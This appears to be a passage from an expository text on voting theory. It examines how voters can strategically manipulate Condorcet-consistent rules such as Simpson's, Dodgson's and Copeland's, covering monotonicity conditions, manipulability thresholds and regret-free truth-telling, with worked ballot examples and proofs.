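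Under one-way monotonicity, if a voter whose sincere ballot is the first of the two can gain by casting the second, a voter whose sincere ballot is the second cannot gain by casting the first. Every successful manipulation therefore also gives, in reverse, an example of a voter who does better by being sincere. In the burying example, a DACEB voter can gain by casting DCAEB, but a voter who sincerely ranks DCAEB would lose by casting DACEB, because that could elect A instead of D. Sanver and Zwicker regard such manipulations as a drawback that comes with having a rule that responds to voters. A voter who is unsure of the other ballots also has some reason not to attempt them.

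Every scoring rule with ties broken in a fixed order satisfies the condition. If a voter moves s from below t to above t, s got no more points than t from the original ballot and gets no fewer from the new one. The change therefore cannot lower s's score relative to t's, so t cannot overtake s.

Simpson's rule violates the condition with only seven voters and no ties, in the example that introduced Moulin's theorem. If the seventh ballot is abcd, c wins, and if it is dcba, b wins. A voter who sincerely ranks abcd prefers b to c, and one who sincerely ranks dcba prefers c to b, so either would gain by reversing their ballot. This happens even though Simpson's rule is monotone and satisfies positive involvement.

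Ordinary and one-way monotonicity are independent. Copeland's rule with fixed-order tie-breaking is monotonic but not one-way monotonic, and Sanver and Zwicker construct an artificial rule for two voters that is one-way monotonic but not monotonic.

### Every Condorcet-consistent rule rewards some complete reversal

Sanver and Zwicker call a rule *half-way monotonic* if no voter can gain by reversing their whole ballot. One-way monotonicity implies this property, and so does participation. Under participation, voting sincerely is never worse than abstaining, and abstaining is never worse than casting the reverse of one's sincere ballot, so reversing cannot help.

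*With four or more candidates and enough voters, no Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule is half-way monotonic.* The proof for four candidates runs as follows.

1. If a group of voters with the same ranking reverse their ballots one at a time, and no single reversal ever helps, then each change of winner is for the worse in their eyes. So it is enough to find a group of identical voters who gain by reversing together.
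2. Suppose y beats x by more than k + 2, where k is the margin of y's worst defeat and all margins are even. Then x cannot win. If it did, (k + 2)/2 voters who rank x last and y just above it could reverse their ballots. This raises y's margin over every other candidate by k + 2 and lowers its margin over x by the same amount, which makes y the Condorcet winner. These voters prefer y to x, so they gain.
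3. Take the ballots 6 adcb, 6 adbc, 10 dbca and 8 bcad, and add 28 copies of each of the 24 possible rankings, so that step 2 always has enough voters of the right kind. The copies do not change any margin.
4. The worst defeats are by 6 votes for a, 14 for b, 18 for c and 10 for d. Since d beats b and c by 14 each, and a beats d by 10, step 2 rules out b, c and d. So a wins.
5. Now four dbac voters reverse their ballots to cabd. Candidate c beats a by 14 and its worst defeat is by 10, while b beats c by 10 and its worst defeat is by 6. Step 2 rules out a and c, so b or d wins. The four voters prefer both to a.

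The proof uses 702 voters, but it never needs more than six ballots of one kind from the copies, so six copies and 174 voters would be enough. *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) points out that the required number grows exponentially with the number of candidates. This left open whether the problem affects moderately sized electorates, which the paper investigates with a SAT solver. The seven-voter example already settles the question for Simpson's rule.

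Sanver and Zwicker find it odd that majority rule satisfies even the strongest of these conditions when there is a Condorcet winner before and after a change, yet every way of extending it to the remaining elections violates a much weaker one. Scoring rules can be manipulated in more elections that have a Condorcet winner, but they satisfy one-way monotonicity in all elections. Sanver and Zwicker suggest that majority rule "paints itself into a corner" by doing too well when there is a Condorcet winner.

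### When the outcome is a set of winners

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner. If the rule returns a set and the voters do not know how the tie will be broken, strategy-proofness depends on how voters compare sets. Brandt and Lederer use a cautious comparison that goes back to Fishburn. A voter prefers the set X to the set Y if they rank every candidate who is only in X above everyone in Y, and everyone in X above every candidate who is only in Y. Then X is at least as good for the voter as Y under every tie-breaking order, and better under some.

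Most familiar rules fail even this test. For example, when the ballots are 2 abc, 2 cab and 1 bca, a and c tie under Simpson's, Young's and Dodgson's rules. If the bca voter casts cba instead, c becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone, which that voter prefers to the tie. Under Black's rule, the same switch changes the winner from a to c.

These ballots are not a counterexample for Copeland's and Fishburn's rules, because all three candidates start out tied under those rules and the voter's favourite, b, also drops out. Fishburn's rule passes the test whenever there are at most four candidates and no tied contests, but it fails with five or more. Copeland's rule fails in general.

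The top tier is strategy-proof for any number of candidates. Brandt and Lederer prove that it is the only strategy-proof rule that depends solely on the margins, returns the same set when every ballot is copied equally often, and can return any set of candidates. Suppose a voter tries to narrow the top tier to a smaller group that they prefer to the rest. An insincere ballot cannot strengthen that group against the others, because the sincere ballot already ranks the whole group above them. So if the group beats everyone else with the insincere ballot, it also does so with the sincere one, and the top tier is already no larger than that group.

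The top tier can contain a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Removing all such candidates first and then taking the top tier of the rest is still strategy-proof, but reversing the two steps is not. These results leave open what happens when someone breaks the tie in a way voters can predict.

### How often groups can manipulate the six rules

Durand measures how vulnerable voting rules are to manipulation by groups. An election is manipulable if some group of voters could change their ballots and get a winner they all prefer. The theoretical part uses a deliberately simple model in which each voter adopts the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. A higher θ means opinion is more concentrated on a common view.

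Each rule has a threshold for θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that an election is manipulable tends to 1 if θ is below the threshold and to 0 if θ is above it, so a lower threshold means a more resistant rule. The table gives the thresholds for the rules compared here and, for contrast, those of three rules that are not Condorcet-consistent.

| Rule | Monotone? | Threshold for m candidates | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
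|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson, Young | yes | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Dodgson | no | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Fewest missing votes | yes | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black | yes | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Copeland | yes | 1/4 if m ≥ 5 | depends on tie-breaking | 25% | 25% |
| Instant runoff | no | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality | yes | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | yes | (m−2)/(m+1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |

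Durand does not include Fishburn's rule, but proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule needs θ above 1/4 to be safe in a large electorate, so this limit also applies to Fishburn's rule.

Durand then tested the order of the rules on two sets of real data. One contains 11,215 elections built from Netflix film ratings, with 3 to 11 candidates and up to 91,880 voters. The other contains 10,044 elections built from 162 political elections, with the many incomplete ballots filled in at random. Because both sets come from a smaller number of originals with random variation added, they provide less independent evidence than their size suggests.

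The political elections are much less manipulable than the other set, but the order of the rules is nearly the same in both and close to the model's prediction. With five or more candidates, the rates for Simpson's and Young's rules differ by less than half a percentage point in both sets. Black's and Copeland's rules are consistently more manipulable than the group that includes Dodgson's. Dodgson's rate is the least certain, because the algorithm left about 5% of cases undecided.

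### What explains the order

Monotonicity does not explain how well these rules resist manipulation by groups. Among the monotonic rules, Simpson's and Young's resist it better than Dodgson's, which is not monotonic, but Black's and Copeland's resist it less well. The best evidence is that electing the candidate with the fewest missing votes repairs Dodgson's violations of monotonicity but leaves the threshold exactly the same. Instant runoff also violates monotonicity, yet it is the most resistant rule in the table, with a manipulation rate below 12% on the Netflix data for every number of candidates.

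The outcome depends on how much a fabricated defeat hurts the Condorcet winner. Suppose c comes first in the reference ranking and a group wants to elect d. In a large electorate, a share (1−θ)/2 of the voters prefer d to c. They can all bury c below a third candidate e, but against e, c keeps the votes of everyone who ranks c above both d and e, a share θ + (1−θ)/3.

- Under Simpson's rule, only c's worst result counts. Candidate c is safe if its remaining share against e exceeds d's share against c, which happens when θ is above 1/7.
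- Under Black's and Copeland's rules, any defeat can be enough, because c is then no longer the Condorcet winner. Candidate c is safe only if its remaining share against e exceeds 1/2, which requires θ above 1/4.
- Under Dodgson's rule and its repaired version, c's shortfalls against all m−2 third candidates add up, while d has a shortfall only against c. The total exceeds d's shortfall when θ is below (m−2)/(4m−5).

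With three candidates there is only a single third candidate, so the sum of the shortfalls gives the same threshold as the largest shortfall. As the number of candidates grows, the sum grows too, and the threshold for Dodgson's rule approaches 1/4.

Durand gives an example with 100 voters: 40 vote abcde, 36 bacde, 12 cdabe and 12 ceabd. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, so all six rules elect a. If the 36 bacde voters move a to the bottom and vote bcdea, a loses to c by 40 to 60, but a still beats b and b still beats c.

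| Rule | Scores after the change | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson | a 40, b 36, c 24 | a |
| Young | a 80, b 72, c 48 | a |
| Fewest missing votes | a 11, b 15, c 27 | a |
| Dodgson | a 22, b 15, c at least 27 | b |
| Black | a 208, b 288, c 284 | b |
| Copeland, Fishburn | a, b and c tie | depends on the tie-break |

Dodgson's rule elects b even though a needs fewer extra votes, because on every ballot where a could gain a vote against c, a must first move past d or e. The rule's dependence on distances, which makes it non-monotone, can therefore also help manipulators. The model's thresholds do not reflect this because such cases become irrelevant in its large electorates, and Durand cannot say how common they are in the data because of the undecided cases.

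When the number of voters is odd, violations of monotonicity cannot make more elections manipulable by groups. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, they occur only when no Condorcet winner exists either before or after the change, and in those elections a group can manipulate every Condorcet-consistent rule by compromising. Whether a group can manipulate an election can therefore differ among the six rules only when there is a Condorcet winner, and the group's only option is then to bury that winner. The violations can, however, let a smaller group succeed. In the 19-ballot example, the two sincere ABDEC voters can elect A under Dodgson's rule by demoting A.

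Sanver and Zwicker point out that a rule can also have few manipulable elections because its results depend little on the ballots. Suppose a rule elects every candidate with at least one first place and breaks ties in the order a, b, c. A voter can manipulate it only if no other voter ranks a first, which almost never happens in a large electorate. The rule therefore looks nearly strategy-proof, but only because it elects a almost regardless of the ballots. Sanver and Zwicker suggest also measuring how often a rule ties and how often it rewards a sincere vote. Durand's figures include neither measure. Simpson's rule has the lowest threshold of the Condorcet-consistent rules in the table, and it also seldom ties in large electorates, so its resistance to manipulation does not come from insensitivity to the ballots.

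## A weaker monotonicity condition and voters' regret

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows voters to know every other ballot, but few do. Many know only who won, or who leads in a poll. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, in nearly all electorates, Condorcet-consistent rules that meet the reordering condition give such voters no reason to be sincere. They also state a lemma that all six rules meet this condition. The lemma is wrong for Fishburn's and Dodgson's rules, but their conclusion still holds for both.

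### Regret-free truth-telling

Suppose a voter casts a sincere ballot and x wins. The voter knows the rule, their own ballot and the winner, but nothing else about the other ballots. A different ballot is a *safe improvement* if, across all combinations of other ballots consistent with this result, it would sometimes elect someone the voter prefers to x and never someone the voter likes less than x. A rule satisfies regret-free truth-telling, or is regret-free, if no voter ever has a safe improvement.

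In symbols, let f(S,Q) be the winner when the voter casts the sincere ballot S and the others cast Q. If some ballot L makes f(L,Q) better for the voter than f(S,Q), there must be ballots Q\* for the others such that f(S,Q\*) = f(S,Q) and f(L,Q\*) is worse than f(S,Q\*). A voter who casts L then risks finding out that the sincere ballot would have been better. Marcelo Fernandez's *Deferred acceptance and regret-free truth-telling* (2018) introduced the idea for two-sided matching markets, such as those between students and schools. Every strategy-proof rule is regret-free, because lying never helps.

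Burying and compromising differ sharply by this standard. When the number of voters is odd and at least three, burying the winner is never a safe improvement under any Condorcet-consistent rule. Suppose w won, and a voter who sincerely prefers w to u considers a ballot that ranks u above w. For all the voter knows, half of the other ballots begin wu and the other half begin uw. Then the sincere ballot makes w the Condorcet winner, beating u by one vote, but the insincere ballot reverses that majority and makes u the Condorcet winner, which is worse for the voter.

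Compromising can be safe. Simpson's rule elects D in the 19-ballot example, where five voters cast ABCDE. If three of them cast BACDE instead, B's score rises from 6 to 9 and B overtakes D, who has 8. Switching carries no risk for these voters when D would otherwise win, because the only candidate they like less than D is E, and swapping A and B changes neither D's score nor E's.

Some rules are regret-free, such as negative plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. A voter whose last choice is w can replace the winner x with someone better only by ranking x last. If there are at least m − 1 voters, the others may have given at least one last place to every candidate except x and w. In that case x wins with no last places if the voter is sincere, and w wins if the voter ranks x last. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that m − 1 voters are also necessary when a fixed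 order breaks ties, but not when a designated voter does. They also show that the *maxmin* rule, which elects the candidate whose lowest place on any ballot is highest, is always regret-free if a designated voter breaks ties. With a fixed order, it is regret-free exactly when n is at least m − 1 or divides m − 1.

These rules protect sincere voters by giving great weight to last places. If 99 voters cast abc and one casts bca, both rules elect b, although 99 of the 100 voters put a first. The Borda count and plurality, which give more weight to first places, are not regret-free with three or more voters and three or more candidates. For plurality, and for every other rule that looks only at first choices, regret-freeness is as demanding as strategy-proofness. If some voter can gain by lying, so can a voter with the same first choice who ranks the winner last, and lying cannot give that voter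 a worse result.

### The reordering condition

Under the reordering condition, if a voter only reorders candidates ranked above the winner, no candidate that voter ranks below the winner gets elected. For instance, if d wins and a voter changes abcde to cabde, the condition allows a, b, c or d to win, but not e.

Arribillaga and colleagues describe the condition as mild, and it is much weaker than Maskin monotonicity, which would require d to win again. It is compatible with Condorcet consistency because the change does not affect any of e's pairwise contests, so it cannot make e the Condorcet winner.

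The reordering condition neither implies monotonicity nor follows from it. With three candidates, every rule satisfies the condition, because a voter who ranks two candidates above the winner must rank the winner last, which leaves no lower-ranked candidate to elect. Baldwin's rule therefore satisfies the condition with three candidates, although the rule is not monotone. Successive elimination, discussed below, is monotone but violates the condition.

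Under this condition, a voter can never do worse by reordering the candidates they rank above the winner. Together with regret-freeness, the condition completely determines the result.

*If a regret-free single-winner rule meets the reordering condition, the winner stays the same whenever a voter reorders only candidates above the winner.*

1. Suppose x wins and a voter reorders the candidates above x. By the condition, the new winner is x or someone above x.
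2. If it is someone above x, a voter who sincerely holds the old ballot gains by casting the new one.
3. Regret-freeness then requires that, for some other ballots, the old ballot elects x and the new one elects someone below x. The condition forbids this, so x must still win.

### The theorem with three voters

*With three voters and three or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule that meets the reordering condition is regret-free.*

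When the ballots form the cycle abc, bca and cab, with any further candidates below these three on every ballot, there is no Condorcet winner, so the rule may elect anyone.

1. Suppose a wins. The bca voter changes to cba, which reorders only candidates above a. Now c beats both a and b by 2 to 1 and is the Condorcet winner, so c must win. But the previous result requires a to win again.
2. Suppose b wins. The cab voter changes to acb, which makes a the Condorcet winner, and the same contradiction follows.
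3. Suppose c wins. The abc voter changes to bac, which makes b the Condorcet winner.
4. Suppose a further candidate wins. All three voters rank a, b and c above that candidate, so any of the three changes gives a contradiction.

In each case, some voter could have done better by casting a different ballot, without risking a worse result. If a wins, for example, the bca voter could have elected c by casting cba. Since a is this voter's last choice, casting cba could not have led to a worse result than a, whatever the other ballots were.

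For larger electorates, Arribillaga and colleagues write the number of voters as 3t + 2s, with t at least 1, which is possible for every number from three upwards except four. They use t ballots of abc, t + s of bca and t + s of cab, so the majorities still form a cycle. The voters who rank the winner third then change their ballots one at a time until another alternative is the Condorcet winner, so at some point one voter's change makes the original winner lose. With five voters, for example, there are 1 abc, 2 bca and 2 cab ballots. If a wins, the two bca voters can make c the Condorcet winner by casting cba.

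The cycle does not work with four voters, but four candidates allow another, with the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Each candidate beats the next by 3 to 1, and d beats a. If a wins, the bcda voter changes to dbca and the cdab voter to dcab. Both voters reorder only candidates they rank above a, and d becomes the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for the other candidates by symmetry. The reordering condition is needed here because the cdab voter ranks b below a and would otherwise risk electing b.

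### Where the theorem stops

The full theorem covers any number of voters except two and four, and also four voters with more than three candidates. These are exactly the electorates in which majorities can form a cycle. Four voters can't produce a cycle among three candidates, because each of the cycle's three victories needs at least three votes, or nine in total, while each ballot can contribute to at most two victories, giving at most eight votes. Two voters can't produce a cycle among any number of candidates, because each victory needs both votes and no ballot can agree with every victory in a cycle.

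The theorem fails in both of the excluded cases. Arribillaga and colleagues give a regret-free rule for four voters and three candidates. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. If two candidates tie, the one who beats the other wins, and if neither does, the tie is broken in the order a, b, c.

To see why it works, consider a voter with the ballot xyz.

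- If x wins, the voter has nothing to gain.
- If z wins, no other ballot this voter could cast changes the result.
- If y wins, the voter can elect x only by ranking y last. The other three voters may have cast yzx, yzx and zyx. With the sincere ballot, y beats both rivals by 3 to 1. With y last, y and z tie head to head, and z has no last places, so z wins. The lie would have replaced the voter's second choice with the third.

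With two voters, a Condorcet winner is a candidate whom both rank first, and the maxmin rule always elects such a candidate. If one of the two voters breaks ties, the rule is regret-free for any number of candidates. It also meets the reordering condition, because reordering the candidates above x doesn't change the lowest place of x or of any candidate below x.

With three candidates, every rule meets the reordering condition, so the theorem requires only Condorcet consistency. Therefore, no Condorcet-consistent rule is regret-free with three candidates and either three voters or at least five.

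### Which of the six rules meet the condition

To apply the theorem to the six rules, Arribillaga and colleagues state as a lemma that all of them meet the reordering condition, whether a fixed order or a designated voter breaks ties. They prove it by noting that when a voter reorders candidates above the winner x, the head-to-head counts of x and of every candidate z below x stay the same.

This is enough for Simpson's and Copeland's rules, where each candidate's score depends only on that candidate's own counts. The scores of x and z do not change, so if x was ahead of z, outright or on the tie-break, it still is. A designated voter who reorders the candidates above x still prefers x to z. For Young's rule, each voter ranks the same candidates below x as before, and the same candidates below z, so x and z have the same pairwise results as before within any group of voters. Under Black's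 rule, neither x nor z can become or stop being the Condorcet winner, and their Borda totals stay the same. A candidate above x may become the Condorcet winner, but the condition allows this.

The argument fails for Fishburn's rule because whether z wins depends on more than z's own contests. A candidate y who eliminates z may stand above x on the changed ballot, and the reordering can add to y's defeats. The ballots bacd, dacb and cbda from the section on Fishburn's rule are an example if the tie-breaking order is changed. When ties go to the first in the order d, a, b, c, the original winner is a, so moving a up is not a reordering above the winner and the condition does not apply. The condition applies with the order d, c, a, b.

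| First voter's ballot | Who beats b | Fishburn's winners | Elected under d, c, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| bacd | c | a, b, c | c |
| abcd | a, c | a, c, d | d |

The voter has only swapped the two candidates above c, yet the winner changes from c to d, whom this voter ranks last. As in the earlier example, b can no longer eliminate d once a beats b.

Letting a designated voter break ties does not fix the rule either. Adding the opposite ballots dcab and bacd leaves every majority unchanged. If the dcab voter breaks ties, that voter picks c from the winning set {a, b, c}. If one of the two bacd voters casts abcd instead, the 3–2 majority for b over a becomes a 3–2 majority for a over b, the winning set becomes {a, c, d}, and the dcab voter picks d.

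Dodgson's rule violates the condition without any tie. This example, which is also new, has seven voters and seven candidates.

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | zaefxbd | zaefxbd |
| 3 | xbzaefd | xbzaefd |
| 1 | bdaxzef | adbxzef |
| Dodgson score of x | **1** | 3 |
| Dodgson score of z | 2 | **2** |

1. Candidate x loses only to a, by 3 to 4, so x is missing one vote. On the last ballot, a stands directly above x, and one swap supplies the vote.
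2. Candidate z loses by 3 to 4 to both x and b. On an xbzaefd ballot, z can pass b and then x in two swaps.
3. Each of the other five candidates needs at least three swaps, so x wins.
4. The last voter now swaps a and b, leaving x in fourth place. Candidate x still loses only to a by one vote, but b and d now stand between a and x, so passing a on this ballot takes three swaps. It also takes three on a zaefxbd ballot.
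5. Candidate z's two swaps are still available, and the other five candidates still need at least three each. So z wins, although the voter who changed ranks z below x.

As with the rule's violations of monotonicity, the cause is that the score depends on how many places a candidate has to move up in voters' rankings. Because the number of voters is odd and there is a single winner each time, the version of the rule and the tie-break make no difference.

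Part of the trouble may be how Arribillaga and colleagues define the Dodgson score. They count the fewest "inversions" that would make a candidate beat or tie every rival, where an inversion reverses two candidates who need not be neighbours on the ballot. If one counts only the reversed comparisons that a candidate needs, the score becomes the number of missing votes. That number depends only on the candidate's own counts, so the lemma holds for the resulting rule, but not for Dodgson's rule as most authors define it.

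The lemma and its proof are in the August 2022 working paper. Arribillaga and colleagues last revised it in March 2025, and the abstract still states the theorem for Condorcet-consistent rules that satisfy the condition and doesn't mention a correction. EconPapers' *Details about Agustín G. Bonifacio*, updated in March 2026, lists only working-paper versions. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, a paper from June 2026, still cites the March 2025 revision.

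### Why Fishburn's and Dodgson's rules still fail

The theorem does not depend on the lemma, but without the lemma it gives no result for Fishburn's and Dodgson's rules when there are more than three candidates. A small change to the ballots fixes this. A voter whose last choice wins cannot get a worse result, so under a regret-free rule that voter cannot change the winner by casting a different ballot. To show that a rule is not regret-free, it is therefore enough to find an election in which someone who ranks the winner last can change the winner, and this needs no reordering condition.

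The further candidates can go in the middle of the ballots instead of at the bottom. With 3t + 2s voters, suppose t cast ab…c, t + s cast bc…a and t + s cast ca…b, where the dots stand for all the other candidates in the same order. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat every other candidate.

*On these ballots, Fishburn's and Dodgson's rules each elect a, b or c.*

1. Under Fishburn's rule, a loses only to c, b only to a, and c only to b. Any other candidate d loses to all three, so a eliminates d. The winning set is {a, b, c}, and the tie-break picks one of them.
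2. Under Dodgson's rule, a is missing votes only against c. On the t + s ballots ca…b, c stands directly above a, and these ballots are enough to supply every missing vote with one swap each.
3. Any other candidate d has the same count against c as a has, namely t, so d is missing as many votes against c. It is also missing votes against a and b. So d's score is higher than a's, and d does not win.

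Whichever of the three wins, a whole group of voters ranks that candidate last. These voters swap their top two candidates.

| Winner | Voters who rank the winner last | Ballot they change to | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | t + s with bc…a | cb…a | c |
| b | t + s with ca…b | ac…b | a |
| c | t with ab…c | ba…c | b |

The voters switch one at a time. The old winner has lost after the last switch, so one of the switches must have unseated that candidate. The voter who made that switch gets someone better than their last choice, and could not have got anyone worse whatever the other ballots were. This is a safe improvement, so neither rule is regret-free. The same proof covers every Condorcet-consistent rule that always elects someone from the top tier, because a, b and c form the top tier on these ballots.

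The four-voter case needs separate ballots. In the paper's three-candidate examples, c is the sole winner until the first voter, who ranks c last, changes their ballot from bac to abc. This produces a tie between a and c, which a wins if the fixed order puts a ahead of c or if the first voter breaks ties.

| Rules | Sincere ballots | Winner | After the first voter casts abc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson, Young, Fishburn, Dodgson (tie-or-beat version) | bac, cba, cba, acb | c | a and c tie |
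| Copeland, Black, Dodgson (strict version) | bac, cab, cba, acb | c | a and c tie |

In the first row, c beats b and ties with a, so c is the only weak Condorcet winner. After the change, a ties with both b and c, so a becomes a weak Condorcet winner too. The four rules in that row elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any.

In the second row, the Copeland scores are 0 for a, −1 for b and 1 for c, and the Borda totals are 4, 3 and 5. After the change, a and c tie with a Copeland score of 1 and a Borda total of 5 each. Arribillaga and colleagues use these ballots only for Copeland's and Black's rules, but the same ballots also work for the strict version of Dodgson's rule, which the first row does not cover. Before the change, c needs one swap and a needs two, and afterwards both need one.

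For Fishburn's rule and both versions of Dodgson's, these examples extend to any number of candidates. The extra candidates go between the candidates ranked second and last on the first voter's ballot, and at the bottom of the other ballots. They lose to a, b and c both before and after the change, so they do not affect the result. The other four rules satisfy the reordering condition, so the theorem covers them when there are four voters and more than three candidates.

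Arribillaga and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for all six rules with at least three voters and three candidates, under either tie-breaking method. They credit part of it to Ulle Endriss and colleagues, who had obtained the result for Simpson's and Copeland's rules with fixed-order tie-breaking in *Strategic voting with incomplete information* (2016).

### Successive elimination

A Condorcet-consistent rule can violate the reordering condition and still not be regret-free. *Successive elimination* takes the candidates in a fixed order, with a majority vote between the first two, then between the survivor and the third, and so on. The same order breaks ties. The United States Congress uses procedures of this type to vote on a motion and its amendments. A Condorcet winner survives every vote it enters, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent.

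It is also monotone. If some voters lift the winner x, the results of the votes held before x enters do not change, so x faces the same opponents and beats them again.

The reordering condition fails because the candidates a voter ranks above the winner can eliminate each other. With the order a, b, c, d and the ballots abdc, acdb, cdab, cbda and dbac, candidate a defeats b and c by 3 to 2 but loses to d by the same margin, so d wins. If the first voter changes abdc to badc, b eliminates a, then c defeats b and d, both by 3 to 2. The voter has reordered only the two candidates above d, but the winner changes from the voter's third choice to their last.

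So a voter who sees d win has reason to be wary of swapping a and b. In other elections, some voters can lie without that risk. On the three-voter cycle abc, bca and cab, with the order a, b, c, candidate a eliminates b and then loses to c, whom the abc voter ranks last. If that voter casts bac instead, b eliminates a and then defeats c by 2 to 1.

Arribillaga and colleagues extend this example to every electorate of three or more. One voter casts ab…c, another casts cab…, half of all voters (rounded down) cast bca…, and the rest cast abc…. Candidate a defeats b, or survives a tie because a comes first in the order. Then c eliminates a and every later candidate. If the first voter instead casts ba…c, b eliminates a and then everyone else.

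With two voters and three candidates, successive elimination is regret-free. Suppose that, in this setting, a regret-free rule treats both voters alike and never elects a candidate if both voters prefer the same other candidate. Then the rule is either successive elimination or a version of maxmin in which the tie-breaks between pairs need not form a consistent order.

### How much information makes lying safe

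To use a safe improvement, a voter has to know before voting who would win. A poll that names only the leader is enough, and a 2012 paper by Annemieke Reijngoud and Endriss on voters' responses to repeated polls includes an equivalent property. But the improvement is safe only if the poll is accurate and the other voters don't change their ballots. If a voter expects c to win and swaps two candidates above c, but the sincere ballot would have elected one of those two, the swap may make that candidate lose. The proofs also show only that safe improvements exist, not how often a voter would have one. For five or more voters, the proofs for all six rules start from a majority cycle and depend on the one ballot that decides the result.

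With more information, lying can become safe even under some regret-free rules. Michele Gori (2021) considers a voter who knows the complete table of head-to-head counts and asks whether any lie is safe given that table. With three or more candidates, every rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences between two candidates sometimes allows a safe lie, including the maxmin rule with fixed-order tie-breaking. Gori also found rules that never allow one, which respect unanimous preferences and are not dictatorships but treat voters unequally.

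Condorcet-consistent rules are harder to manipulate when voters have less information. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a lie an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of voting sincerely, or if its worst is better than the sincere worst. A voter can make this comparison without knowing anything about the other ballots. Haris Aziz and Alexander Lam (2021) showed that Condorcet-consistent rules allow no obvious manipulation.

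With three or more voters, the proof is short. If all the others rank the voter's favourite first, the favourite wins when the voter is sincere, so no lie can improve the best case. If all the others rank the voter's last choice first, that candidate is the Condorcet winner however the voter votes, so no lie can improve the worst case.
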